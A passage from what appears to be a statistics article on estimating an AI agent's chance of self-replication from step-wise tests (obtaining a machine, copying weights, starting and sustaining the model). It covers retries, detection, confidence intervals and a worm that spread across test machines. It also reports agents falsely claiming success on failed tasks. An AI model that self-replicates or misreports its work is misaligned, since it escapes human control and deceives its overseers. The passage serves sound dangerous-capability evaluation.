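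A step where the rates seem to differ is worth testing separately. The testers can save the machines that the agent obtained, as Højmark and colleagues did with their agents' successful runs, and compare copying from those with copying from the hand-made state. If the agent succeeded in 25 of 50 attempts from its own machines and 35 of 50 from the testers' machine, the difference would be borderline statistically significant. This comparison takes 100 attempts, but each covers only one step.

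Another check that needs relatively few attempts is to let the agent do two neighbouring steps without help between them. Starting from a prepared machine, the agent in the running example should copy the weights and start the model in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of attempts. A much lower rate would indicate a problem in the transition, such as the handover between Palisade's two agents. With an expected success rate of 35%, a few dozen attempts are enough to reveal a large gap. However, this test can miss effects that build up over a whole run, such as a context window that fills up only near the end.

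Testers can look for shared causes by splitting the results of each step by environment. Suppose they made 10 of the 20 attempts at each step with one cloud provider and 10 with another, and got the hypothetical results below.

| Step | Both providers | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a machine | 16/20 | 9/10 | 7/10 |
| Copy the weights | 14/20 | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| Start the model | 10/20 | 8/10 | 2/10 |
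| Keep it running | 12/20 | 9/10 | 3/10 |
| Product | 16.8% | 58% | 2.1% |

If the agent is equally likely to meet either provider, its estimated chance of replicating is the average of 58% and 2.1%, or 30%. The step totals are the same as before, but the estimate has almost doubled. It would also change if one provider were more common in deployment.

It helps to split the results by, for example, hardware type, prompt version or kind of security flaw. Palisade Research lists four kinds of flaw in its hacking test: hash bypass, server-side template injection, SQL injection and broken access control. An agent may be able to exploit only some of these, so a single average over all four could hide a large difference between targets.

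Testers should choose the split before they see the results. With ten attempts per provider, chance alone will produce some large differences, and anyone who tries enough splits will find one that raises the estimate. Splitting also can't reveal a cause that nobody recorded, such as a temporary network fault. Complete runs include the effects of such causes if testers spread the runs over the range of conditions the agent would meet in deployment. Twenty runs on one unusually easy network would only measure how well the agent does on that network.

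## How retrying failed steps changes the probability

The products so far apply to an agent that gets one attempt at each step. Outside a test, an agent can often retry a failed step, which may raise the probability of replication greatly or hardly at all.

### Retries that an attempt already contains

Measured success rates already include some retrying. Air and colleagues counted each autonomous session as one run, so a run could still succeed if some commands failed and the agent corrected them. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) likewise allows one attempt to be a whole chain of self-correction, provided that separate attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

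An evaluator who adjusts a success rate for retries it already includes will count those retries twice. Suppose a file transfer works 45% of the time, and the invented agent has time for two transfers within one attempt at copying the weights. It then passes the step in 1 − 0.55² = 70% of attempts, the rate in the invented evaluation. If an evaluator reasons that the agent could try again, and so raises the 70% to 1 − 0.3² = 91%, the new figure describes an agent with time for four transfers.

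Extra retries belong in the calculation only if they begin after the measured attempt would have ended. For example, when the agent gives up or runs out of context, its harness may restart it with a fresh budget.

### Retrying until success or a fatal failure

Let p be the single-attempt rate at a step, and d the share of failures that the agent notices and can reverse. After such a failure it is back where it was before the attempt. All other failures are fatal, either because the agent doesn't notice them or because it can't undo them. If the agent retries for as long as it can, its probability r of eventually passing the step satisfies

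r = p + (1 − p) × d × r.

The first term is immediate success. The second is a reversible failure, after which the agent faces the same situation again. Solving for r gives

r = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

The denominator is the probability that a try ends in success or fatal failure, so r is the share of those tries that succeed. The next table applies the formula to the invented evaluation, using the same d at every step.

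| Share of failures noticed and reversible (d) | Obtain a machine | Copy the weights | Start the model | Keep it running | All four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 60% | 16.8% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 76% | 57% | 67% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 82% | 67% | 75% | 37% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 90% | 80% | 86% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 96% | 91% | 94% | 80% |

If half of all failures are reversible, retrying raises the probability of replication from 16.8% to about 37%. A limit of three tries per step still gives 36%, because by then the agent has nearly always succeeded or failed irreversibly. Beyond that point, improving the agent's ability to notice and undo mistakes helps far more than allowing more tries.

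The value of d probably differs between steps, because some failures are easier to notice or undo than others. If d is 0.9 at the first three steps and zero at the last, the invented agent replicates 51% of the time, and more retries at the earlier steps cannot raise that above 60%.

Testers can estimate d from attempts they have already made. The invented evaluation includes 28 failures, and for each one testers could check whether the agent reported a problem and whether the machine was still usable. They would have to inspect the machine before resetting it.

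### False successes

A false success is a step that the agent treats as complete when it isn't. For example, the agent might not notice that its copy of the weights is damaged, and try to start a model from it. The next step may expose the mistake. In this case the model won't start, and an agent that works out why can go back and redo the copy. If the false success is on the last step, no later step can expose it.

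Agents often claim success on tasks they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failures on the successor to τ-bench and compared the agents' closing messages with the state of the database. Agents claimed success in 45% of the failures on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks. They clearly acknowledged 38% and 28% respectively, and the remaining messages were ambiguous. If acknowledging a failure is a fair sign of noticing it, d is at most 55% for the airline tasks and 53% for the retail tasks. These limits don't account for whether the failures were reversible.

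On telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, false claims made up only 3% of failures. Some replication steps allow a similar check, such as sending the copy a request and seeing whether it answers, so d may be higher for those steps than customer-service data suggest.

Newer models still misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files small enough to fit in their context. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 80.4% of the reports on those runs, they claimed full coverage or didn't disclose the gap. Some of these agents may have known they had skipped files, but this makes no difference to the retry formula, because an agent that knowingly leaves a step unfinished doesn't retry it either.

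An evaluator therefore can't use the agent's own report as the score. In the invented model-starting step, p is 0.5. Suppose d is also 0.5 and every fatal failure is a false success. An agent with unlimited tries would then always end up reporting success, but a third of those reports would be false.

Research on code generation had already established that imperfect checking limits the benefit of retries. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed a small set of tests, then tested that program on a much larger set. Some accepted programs were wrong, and generating more programs could not remove that risk. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit for the four models they examined was five attempts or fewer. The share of accepted programs that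 were wrong also rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks early, leaving mostly hard ones for later attempts.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this process. Suppose that a checker accepts correct results with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f. One try then yields an accepted correct result with probability a = τp, and an accepted result of either kind with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the agent submits the first accepted result, the probability that it is correct after up to N tries is

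(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N grows, this approaches a/s. When the checker never rejects correct work (τ = 1) and f = 1 − d, the limit equals the retry formula. The limit can be very low for a weak agent. If p is 0.1 and the agent mistakes half of its failures for successes, its chance of passing the step is 18% with unlimited tries, and nearly that high after five. An agent with the same p that recognized every failure would pass 41% of the time within five tries and 65% within ten.

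A value of d measured on a weak model may be too high for a stronger one. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the wrong programs written by more accurate models were harder to catch. Only 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's.

More checking doesn't always help. On one mathematics benchmark, a majority vote of nine AI judgements accepted 53% of wrong answers, compared with 51% for a single judgement, because most of the nine judgements were mistaken about many of the wrong answers. But the same method reduced false acceptances on a set of science questions.

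### What a failure erases

So far, a reversible failure has meant that the agent loses only the current try. In practice, a failed step can also undo earlier ones. For example, the agent may still have the machine and the weights after the model crashes, but it has to start over if the owner shuts the machine down.

To see the difference, give the invented agent at most twelve tries at single steps and assume that it notices every failure. If it keeps its progress and gets three tries at each step, it replicates with probability

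(1 − 0.2³) × (1 − 0.3³) × (1 − 0.5³) × (1 − 0.4³) = 79%.

If the agent must start over after any failure and gets three runs, the probability is 1 − (1 − 0.168)³ = 42%. Three runs also involve at most twelve tries at individual steps, but usually fewer, since a run ends when a step fails. Both figures rise if the agent can use all twelve tries on whichever steps need them.

| Limit on tries | Progress kept | Restart after every failure |
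|---|---|---|
| Three at each step, or three complete runs | 79% | 42% |
| Twelve in total, used as needed | 99% | 53% |

For weak agents the gap becomes enormous. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive approximations for an agent that passes each of k steps with the same small probability p and has B tries at single steps:

P(replication) ≈ B × pᵏ if every failure erases all progress,

P(replication) ≈ (B × p)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps all progress.

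In the first case, the agent needs k successes in a row. Such a streak could begin at about B of the tries, with probability pᵏ at each. In the second case, every success moves the agent forward, so any k successes among the B tries are enough, and there are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose their positions.

With p = 0.001, k = 4 and B = 100, the first formula, in which failures erase progress, gives 100 × 0.001⁴ = 10⁻¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The second, in which progress is kept, gives 0.1⁴/24 ≈ 0.000004, or one in 240,000, which is about 42,000 times as high. (The exact probability with progress kept is about one in 275,000.) Doubling the number of tries doubles the first probability but multiplies the second by sixteen. For the same reason, a test record without any successes can rule out success in much larger campaigns if failures erase progress than if progress is kept.

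The approximations hold only if B × pᵏ is small in the first case and B × p is small in the second. The invented agent's success rates on the steps are far too high for either approximation. With twelve tries and a 50% success rate at every step, the second formula would give 54, but a probability can't exceed 1.

Real tasks often fall between the two extremes. Suppose the weak agent's progress is saved once it has copied the weights. A failure before then sends it back to the beginning, and a later failure sends it back to that checkpoint. The agent needs two separate streaks of two successes, so the probability that it replicates is about B² × p⁴/2, or one in 200 million. This is 50 times the probability without a checkpoint.

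Evaluators therefore need to know what agents can save. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) gave an agent that operates a desktop computer more attempts at tasks it had failed. The agent succeeded more often when they returned it to an earlier point in its failed run than when it started the task afresh with the same number of retries, even when they chose the point at random. This advantage shrank as the number of retries grew. However, the researchers restored the earlier states themselves, and agents rarely tried to undo their own mistakes unless a separate procedure prompted them to. A test that restores the last good state after every failure can therefore overstate what an agent would achieve by itself.

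Keeping earlier progress can also lower the chance of success if that progress includes a mistake. In software-repair experiments, Shen and colleagues found that each of 47 failed runs reached a point after which the agent had almost no chance of succeeding if it continued. Starting again at the best moment, with the remaining budget, would have raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%, but an agent would have to recognize that moment. When Shen and colleagues restarted runs at the step where an AI judge saw the first mistake, the expected success rate fell by three to eight percentage points.

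### Trying again against the same obstacle

The formulas for repeated tries assume that each try has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. This assumption holds when failures are random. In a small test of robot-control software, *AEROS* (2026) deliberately introduced a fault that occurred half of the time. One retry raised the success rate from 49% to 79%, close to the 75% expected if the tries are independent.

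Many obstacles are still there on the next try. Take the earlier case of an agent that passes a step 90% of the time in half of all environments and 10% of the time in the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, so ten independent tries would almost always be enough (99.9%). But if all ten take place in the same environment, the probability is

((1 − 0.1¹⁰) + (1 − 0.9¹⁰)) / 2 = (1.00 + 0.65) / 2 = 83%.

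The first failure is strong evidence that the environment is difficult. It lowers the chance that the next try succeeds from 50% to 18%, and a second failure lowers it to 11%.

With several steps, as with single attempts, the averaging over environments has to come last, after accounting for retries and multiplying across steps. Suppose the agent needs to pass four such steps in the same environment, keeps its progress, and gets ten tries at each. It almost always finishes in an easy environment and finishes 0.65⁴ = 18% of the time in a hard one, so it replicates 59% of the time overall. Raising the single-step 83% to the fourth power gives 46%, which is too low because an agent that passes one step is probably in an easy environment. Treating all tries as independent gives 99.6%, which is much too high.

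This effect can be large. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solved 61%, because it could almost never solve 44 of the 128 problems. Shen and colleagues' agent succeeded in 68% of its runs. If the runs had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved practically every task at least once in eight runs. It solved 77 of the 150 tasks every time and 28 never, so it solved 81% at least once.

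How much retries help also depends on the kind of task. *VRL-Bench* (2026) gave agents up to six trials at each computer task. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash later succeeded on 76 of the 157 simple web exercises it had failed on its first trial (48%), but on only 6 of the 61 such tasks in a simulated shop (10%). When the agent could learn from its failures through the study's own memory method, these rates rose to 75% and 36%. An agent that keeps notes can therefore become more likely to succeed with each failure, the opposite of what happened in the two-environment example.

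Switching to another model may help less than one would expect. Iyengar found that the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual problems had a correlation of 0.80, and that all 175 submitted systems failed the same 26 of 500 software-repair tasks.

Moving to another target can be much more effective than retrying the same one. After one failure in the two-environment example, the agent has an 18% chance if it tries again there and a 50% chance in a new, randomly chosen environment. One try in each of ten separate environments gives the full 99.9%. This assumes that the agent can find ten targets, and the agent loses any progress tied to the ones it leaves. Ten retries can therefore raise the probability of success much less for an agent confined to one company's network than for an agent with access to the whole internet.

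### Costs, lockouts and detection

A campaign ends when the agent runs out of tries, and the reason it runs out affects the probability. Some limits are fixed in advance. If each attempt means renting a $20 machine and the agent has $100, it gets five attempts. Over five complete runs, the invented agent replicates with probability 1 − 0.832⁵ = 60%.

Careless retries can use up that money faster. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes agents that check a system's state before repeating an action from those that repeat it without checking. Without the check, the action may take effect twice. For instance, an agent that misses the confirmation of its first rental might pay for a second machine.

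Lockouts and detection are less predictable, because any failure might be the last. The retry formula covers them if the evaluator counts every failure that ends the campaign as fatal. Suppose that the invented agent makes complete runs and that each failed run has a 10% chance of alerting a defender who stops the campaign. Its probability of replicating is

0.168 / (0.168 + 0.832 × 0.1) = 67%.

If the agent never succeeded, such a campaign would last ten runs on average. A fixed limit of ten runs gives a higher probability of success, 84%, because some campaigns under the 10% risk end after one or two runs, and the extra runs in unusually long campaigns don't make up for this. Using the average number of runs as k in the pass@k formula therefore overestimates the chance of success. If half of all failed runs alert a defender, the probability falls to 29%.

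A defender may also notice a successful step, such as a login or a large file transfer. If this happens before the copy is running, it lowers the success rate at the next step as well as limiting retries. A test without defenders measures neither effect.

### Guan and colleagues' week-long campaigns

The worm that Guan and colleagues built had unusually many chances to retry. In 15 runs of a week each, it identified an average of 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and replicated to 20.4. These figures are for whole campaigns, in which a machine counted as a success if any copy of the worm got in, even after other copies had failed.

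Single attempts succeeded much less often. The worm identified the vulnerability in 82% of its attempts and gained control in 44%. Guan and colleagues also report that it replicated to 88% of the machines it controlled. That figure matches 20.4 divided by 23.1, so it may include retries. Multiplying 44% by 88% suggests that a single attempt at a machine led to replication no more than about 39% of the time, but the worm reached 62% of the machines within a week. An evaluator who treated that 62% as a single-attempt rate when multiplying success rates, and then allowed for retries, would count the week's retries twice.

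The worm's failure to capture every machine on the network also suggests that some obstacles persisted between attempts. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, ten attempts per machine would have captured practically the whole network. The worm controlled 70% of it on average. (The paper's summary gives 73.8%, which is the number of machines controlled divided by the number of vulnerabilities identified.) The worm's spread slowed as the remaining machines became harder to capture.

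The 44% gives extra weight to hard machines, because the worm attacked them repeatedly and usually left easy ones alone after capturing them. If it captured one machine on the first try and another on the tenth, pooling the attempts would give 2 successes in 11, or 18%, while averaging the two machines' rates would give 55%. Guan and colleagues therefore averaged by machine when they compared types of vulnerability, and got 52% for one broad class and 55% for the other. These averages are closer to the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen machine succeeds, while the pooled 44% is the share of the worm's actual attempts that succeeded.

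The attempts were also not independent. Copies shared passwords and other discoveries, which could make later attempts easier, but a failed attempt sometimes left the target unresponsive for the next copy. Correcting for either effect would require a record of each machine's state before every attempt.

"Replicated" also had a narrower meaning in these campaigns than in Palisade's test. To run many campaigns at once, the researchers ran the language model on a shared pool of graphics processors, so a new copy of the worm's software didn't have to install its own model. They tested model installation separately by giving the agent full administrative access to machines with graphics processors. The agent set up both the model and the worm in 22 of 32 attempts (69%), and copied the worm's software alone in 30 of 32 (94%). It also had ready-made tools for installing itself, so it could skip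 much of the work that Palisade's agents had to do.

The worm sometimes rewrote its own code, so Guan and colleagues didn't rely on its logs. They used separate programs to confirm that it had control of the machines and that a copy was running, which kept false successes out of the totals. But every machine had at least one planted vulnerability, and none had active defences. Failed attempts therefore did the worm little harm beyond lost time, whereas on a monitored network some of them could have ended the campaign.

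## Confidence intervals for a product of small samples

The invented agent's 16.8% comes from 80 attempts, 20 at each step, and another 80 would almost certainly give a different figure. If the agent had by luck started the model 12 times in 20 instead of 10, with everything else unchanged, the estimate would have been 20.2%, a fifth higher.

Several methods calculate a 95% confidence interval for a single success rate. With a reliable method, the interval contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated evaluations, but the percentage is often lower for the most familiar method when each evaluation has only ten or twenty attempts.

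### Intervals for one step

The familiar method takes the observed rate p̂ from n attempts and calculates

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve (the normal distribution). With few attempts, this approximation can produce nonsensical intervals. Claude Opus 4 made two working copies in 36 runs of the hacking test by Air and colleagues, for which the formula gives an interval from −2% to 13%. In the same test, all nine of Qwen3.5-122B's successful transfers to the first target led to a running model. The formula then gives an interval from 100% to 100%, although nine attempts can't prove that the model will always start.

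The intervals are also too narrow on average. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 evaluations with known success rates and between 3 and 100 questions each. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Coverage is much lower for weak agents. If an agent's true rate is 5% and testers give it 20 attempts, the formula's interval contains the true rate 64% of the time, mainly because 36% of such 20-attempt tests produce no successes and therefore an interval of zero width.

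Three other methods avoid this. The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but calculates its spread from each candidate rate p instead of the observed one. It contains every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each count. For Qwen3.5-122B's 9 successes in 47 runs, the lower limit is 9.2%, because an agent with that true rate would succeed nine or more times in 2.5% of batches of 47 runs. The upper limit is 33.3%, the rate at which nine or fewer successes would occur in 2.5% of batches. Scholz (2007) derives these limits in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters* and shows that their coverage never falls below the target, whatever the true rate. Coverage usually exceeds the target because counts are whole numbers.

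The Bayesian method starts from a prior, a distribution describing what the evaluator believes about the rate before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible beforehand, after s successes in n attempts the rate has a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1. The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution.

For 9 successes in 47 trials, the Wilson interval is 10.4% to 32.5% and the beta distribution interval is 10.5% to 32.6%. Both are close to the Clopper-Pearson interval. Air and colleagues plotted Wilson intervals, so their 19% is best read as between about a tenth and a third.

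The next table applies all four methods to the running example.

| Step | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a machine (16/20) | 62–98% | 58–92% | 56–94% | 58–92% |
| Copy the weights (14/20) | 50–90% | 48–85% | 46–88% | 48–85% |
| Start the model (10/20) | 28–72% | 30–70% | 27–73% | 30–70% |
| Keep it running (12/20) | 39–81% | 39–78% | 36–81% | 38–78% |

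The methods give similar results for mid-range success rates but differ near zero. For the agent with a true rate of 5% and 20 attempts, Wilson intervals contain the true rate 92% of the time and Clopper-Pearson intervals 98%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or beta intervals because Clopper-Pearson is wider than it needs to be. Scholz prefers Clopper-Pearson for rare accidents and treats the extra width as a precaution. An evaluator who wants an upper limit on a dangerous capability has good reason to use Clopper-Pearson too.

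### How the errors combine

The variance of a product of independent estimates, divided by the square of the product, is approximately the sum of one term per step:

relative variance ≈ Σ (1 − pᵢ)/(nᵢpᵢ).

With sᵢ successes in nᵢ attempts, each term equals 1/sᵢ − 1/nᵢ, so the precision depends mostly on the number of successes. For the running example the sum is

0.0125 + 0.0214 + 0.05 + 0.0333 = 0.117.

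Its square root is 0.34, so the standard error is 34% of the estimate, or 5.8 percentage points. Nearly half of the variance comes from starting the model, the weakest step.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors would give an interval of 5.5% to 28%. A logarithmic scale suits a product better, because its errors multiply. On that scale, the interval runs from 16.8% / e^(1.96 × 0.34) to 16.8% × e^(1.96 × 0.34), or 9% to 33%.

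Bache (1976), in *Approximate Confidence Limits for a Product of Independent Positive Random Variables*, used the same transformation for NATO's anti-submarine exercises, where success required detecting, classifying, locating and attacking a submarine. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. As the number of steps grows, the distribution of the sum approaches a bell curve, so the distribution of the product approaches a lognormal, which has a longer tail on the high side.

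The variance formula assumes that the sampling errors at different steps are independent. This holds if testers make separate attempts at each step, even when the steps themselves depend on each other. But the formula is an approximation for large samples. A step where every attempt succeeded adds no variance, however few the attempts, and a step with no successes makes the sum infinite.

### Why multiplying the ends does not work

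Multiplying the four lower Clopper-Pearson limits together, and then the four upper ones, usually gives an interval that is far too wide. Here the interval is 2.5% to 49%. For the true probability to be 2.5%, the agent would have had to be very lucky in all four samples. That seldom happens when the errors are independent, because a lucky result at one step tends to offset an unlucky one at another. On the logarithmic scale, 2.5% is more than five standard errors below the estimate.

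However, this method does not guarantee 95% coverage. The product is certain to lie between the multiplied ends only if all four intervals contain their true rates. If each does so 95% of the time, all four do so 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. To guarantee 95% coverage for the product, each step needs an interval of about 98.7%, and the multiplied ends then run from 1.4% to 58%.

### Simulating the product

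A better interval takes a few lines of code:

1. For each step, draw a rate at random from its beta distribution, with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1.
2. Multiply the drawn rates.
3. Repeat at least 10,000 times and sort the products.
4. Report the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

For the running example, the interval is about 7% to 27%, with a median of 15%. It lies below the logarithmic interval because the prior in effect adds one success and one failure to every step. This lowers the three observed rates that are above 50% and leaves the fourth, which is exactly 50%, unchanged.

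The effect grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent passes each of ten steps in 9 of 10 attempts. Multiplying the observed rates gives 0.9¹⁰ = 35%, while the simulated products average (10/12)¹⁰ = 16%. Uniform priors for the ten rates imply a prior expectation of one in 1,024 for the whole task, so they are not neutral about it. Another common prior, which adds half a success and half a failure to each step's results, raises the average to 23%. If changing the prior moves the answer this much, the evaluator needs more attempts. In the running example, the same change moves the upper end of the interval only from 27% to 28%.

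Reliability engineers face a similar problem when they estimate a system's reliability from tests of its parts. In *Lower System Reliability Bounds from Binary Failure Data Using Bootstrapping*, Leemis calculated a lower limit for a system of three parts that had passed 21 of 23, 27 of 28 and 82 of 84 tests. He used a bootstrap, which repeatedly simulates new test counts from the observed rates and multiplies the resulting rates, and got a 95% lower limit of 0.746. But a bootstrap treats a part that passed 2 out of 2 tests the same as one that passed 100 out of 100, because neither ever fails in the simulation. For parts with perfect records, Leemis therefore drew the rates from a beta distribution instead.

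When the second part's record improved to 28 of 28, the lower limit under a uniform prior barely changed, at about 0.748. Other priors gave limits from 0.725 to 0.783. Leemis called the uniform prior overly pessimistic about the part. Such pessimism is at least cautious when an engineer has to show that a system works, but in a test of self-replication it errs in the dangerous direction, by making the agent look less capable than its record suggests.

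### Exact limits

Limits with guaranteed coverage for a product go back to Buehler (1957), in *Confidence Intervals for the Product of Two Binomial Parameters*. To get a 95% upper limit on the probability of replication this way, the evaluator first ranks every possible set of results, for example by the product of the observed rates. The evaluator then finds all combinations of true rates that give more than a 5% chance of a result ranked as low as the actual one or lower. The limit is the largest product among those combinations. It has at least 95% coverage whatever the true rates are, and no other limit that follows the same ranking and keeps this guarantee is tighter.

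Buehler's method can give a much higher lower limit than multiplying adjusted limits. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two parts that passed 6 of 6 and 8 of 8 tests. Multiplying the 95% lower limits for each part gives a 90% lower limit of 0.417 for the pair. Buehler's method gives 0.681 from the same data.

The difficulty is computational, because the four-step evaluation has 21⁴ = 194,481 possible results and the search has to cover every combination of four true rates. A search that stops early may miss the extreme combination and report a limit that is too tight. In Li's example, an incomplete search could return 0.7225 instead of 0.681. If the parts' true rates were 0.8 and 0.9, the system would work 72% of the time, just below the reported limit, and a perfect test record would occur 11.3% of the time. The limit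 would then be wrong at least 11.3% of the time, when a 90% limit should be wrong at most 10% of the time. Li prevents this by tracking how far the search could still be from the true answer, but tested the program only on systems of one and two parts.

Exact limits can also give odd results. Reiser and Jaegar (1991), in *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability*, give examples in which a higher estimate of reliability has a longer interval. The simulation is good enough for most evaluations, provided the evaluator checks it with a second prior. The exact method is worth the extra work when someone will rely on its guarantee, for instance to decide whether a model stays below an agreed risk threshold.

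### Step tests compared with complete runs

The proof by Højmark and colleagues that step tests reduce variance is short. With n attempts at each step, the relative variance of the product is Σ(1/pᵢ − 1)/n. With n complete runs, it is (1/P − 1)/n, where P is the product of the rates. Writing xᵢ for 1/pᵢ − 1, the claim becomes

1 + x₁ + x₂ + … ≤ (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…,

which holds because multiplying out the right side produces everything on the left plus further terms that can't be negative. In the running example the two sides are 3.3 and 6.0. The proof uses the approximate variance formula, but the inequality also holds for the exact variance.

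With equal n, the step tests take more work, 80 attempts against 20 complete runs. It is fairer to compare the two methods at equal precision. Matching the precision of the 80 attempts would take 42 complete runs, which would involve about 111 attempts at single steps, so the step tests save a modest amount of work. For the agent that completes one run in a thousand, the same 80 attempts match the precision of about 1,080 complete runs.

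More attempts reduce variance but not bias. In the earlier example of the testers' fast machine, the product was 16.8% and the true probability was 12%. With 20 attempts per step, the interval is 9% to 33%, which contains the true probability. With 200 attempts per step and the same observed rates, the interval narrows to 14% to 21% and excludes it. Likewise, more attempts per milestone would have narrowed the intervals around the low estimates that Højmark and colleagues got for tasks with several valid solutions, but would not have corrected those estimates.

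### Dividing a fixed number of attempts

An evaluator with a fixed total can lower the variance by moving attempts to the steps where they help most. One more attempt at a step reduces the relative variance by about (1 − p)/(pn²). The best division makes this reduction equal at all steps, which requires

n proportional to √((1 − p)/p).

For the running example, the square roots are 0.50, 0.65, 1 and 0.82, so the 80 attempts divide into 13, 18, 27 and 22. Starting the model gets the largest share, about a third. This reduces the standard error only slightly, from 34% to 33% of the estimate, as if the testers had made five more attempts.

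How the attempts are divided matters much more when one step is far weaker than the rest. Suppose an agent passes three steps 95% of the time and the fourth 5% of the time. The rule assigns 69 of 80 attempts to the fourth step and about four to each of the others. This reduces the relative variance to a third of its value under equal division, and the chance of seeing no success at the weak step from 36% to 3%.

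Evaluators don't know the success rates beforehand, so a practical plan is to start with perhaps ten attempts at each step and then use the formula to allocate the rest. Four attempts are too few to show that a supposedly easy step isn't easy. In the example, making ten attempts at each easy step and 50 at the hard one still removes most of the excess variance. If attempts differ in cost, the evaluator divides each square root by the square root of the cost, so a step that is four times as expensive gets half as many attempts as it otherwise would. If every attempt fails, the observed rates give no guidance, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues derive a different rule for this case, which divides attempts equally among the steps that limit the campaign.

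With very few attempts, the estimate will be imprecise however testers divide them among the steps. To estimate the running example's probability to within a factor of 1.5 in either direction, testers need about 55 attempts at each step. To estimate it to within a factor of 1.25, they need about 180 at each step.

### Repeating one task and testing many

"Obtain a machine" covers many tasks, with different providers, security flaws and hardware, but all these intervals treat it as a single task with one success rate. An interval from 20 attempts at one of these tasks applies only to that task.

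Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error. If testers pick M tasks at random and run each N times, the variance of the average success rate is

τ²/M + v/(MN),

where τ² is the variance of the true success rates between tasks, and v is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs per task shrink only the second term.

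In the earlier case of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time in half of all environments and 10% of the time in the other half, τ² is 0.16 and v is 0.09. Twenty attempts in one environment estimate the overall rate of 50% with a standard error of 41 percentage points, and a million attempts in that environment would only reduce it to 40. With one attempt in each of twenty environments, the standard error is 11 points.

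Measurements on real agents support spreading attempts over more tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on each question of two benchmarks. On GAIA, differences between questions accounted for 30% to 77% of the variance, depending on the model and the difficulty level. They calculate that 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. This assumes that differences between tasks contribute five times as much variance as randomness between runs of the same task, a higher ratio than they found on either benchmark. With the lowest share found on GAIA, 30%, the reduction is still 61%.

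Near-copies of a task don't count as new tasks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared sets of 100 school mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, the score's standard deviation was 2.7 points. When ten templates supplied ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, and in the second they contained the right score only 51% of the time. Software-repair tasks from the same code repository were much less alike than variants of the same template. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

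Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per source and ρ is the correlation between results from the same source. Suppose the testers in the running example made their 20 attempts at each step in four environments, five in each, and that ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the 20 attempts give about as much information as nine independent ones. The interval for replication widens from 9–33% to 6–45%. It would be even wider if all four steps used the same four environments, because the errors at different steps would be related.

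Researchers can't estimate ρ from an evaluation with only one source, but Qiu found that they can instead use an estimate from earlier data on the same kind of task. Intervals widened using that estimate contained the right score 93% to 98% of the time for single-attempt rates, although as little as 76% of the time for pass@16.

Palisade's 47 runs all attacked the same web application with the same flaw, so the interval of 10% to 33% is right for that target and prompt mix but too narrow for vulnerable servers in general. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs and 6 of 94 against Palisade's later targets, with Wilson intervals of 5% to 15% and 3% to 13%. Pooling all 255 runs would give an interval of 7% to 14%, but this wrongly assumes that every run had the same success rate. Treating the three batches as three draws from a population of targets gives an interval of 0 to 28% for the average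 target. Even this assumes that the batches differed only in target, when the later ones also differed in who had set up the attacking machine.

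## What can be concluded when a step has never succeeded

Suppose that the agent in the running example had failed all 20 attempts to start the model, with its other results unchanged. The product would be

0.8 × 0.7 × 0 × 0.6 = 0,

however well the agent did at the other steps. But an agent that can start a model 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. Zero is therefore a poor estimate, and the evaluator needs an upper limit instead.

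### An upper limit for one step and for the chain

An agent with success rate p fails all of n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to a chosen level α, such as 5% for a 95% limit:

p = 1 − α^(1/n).

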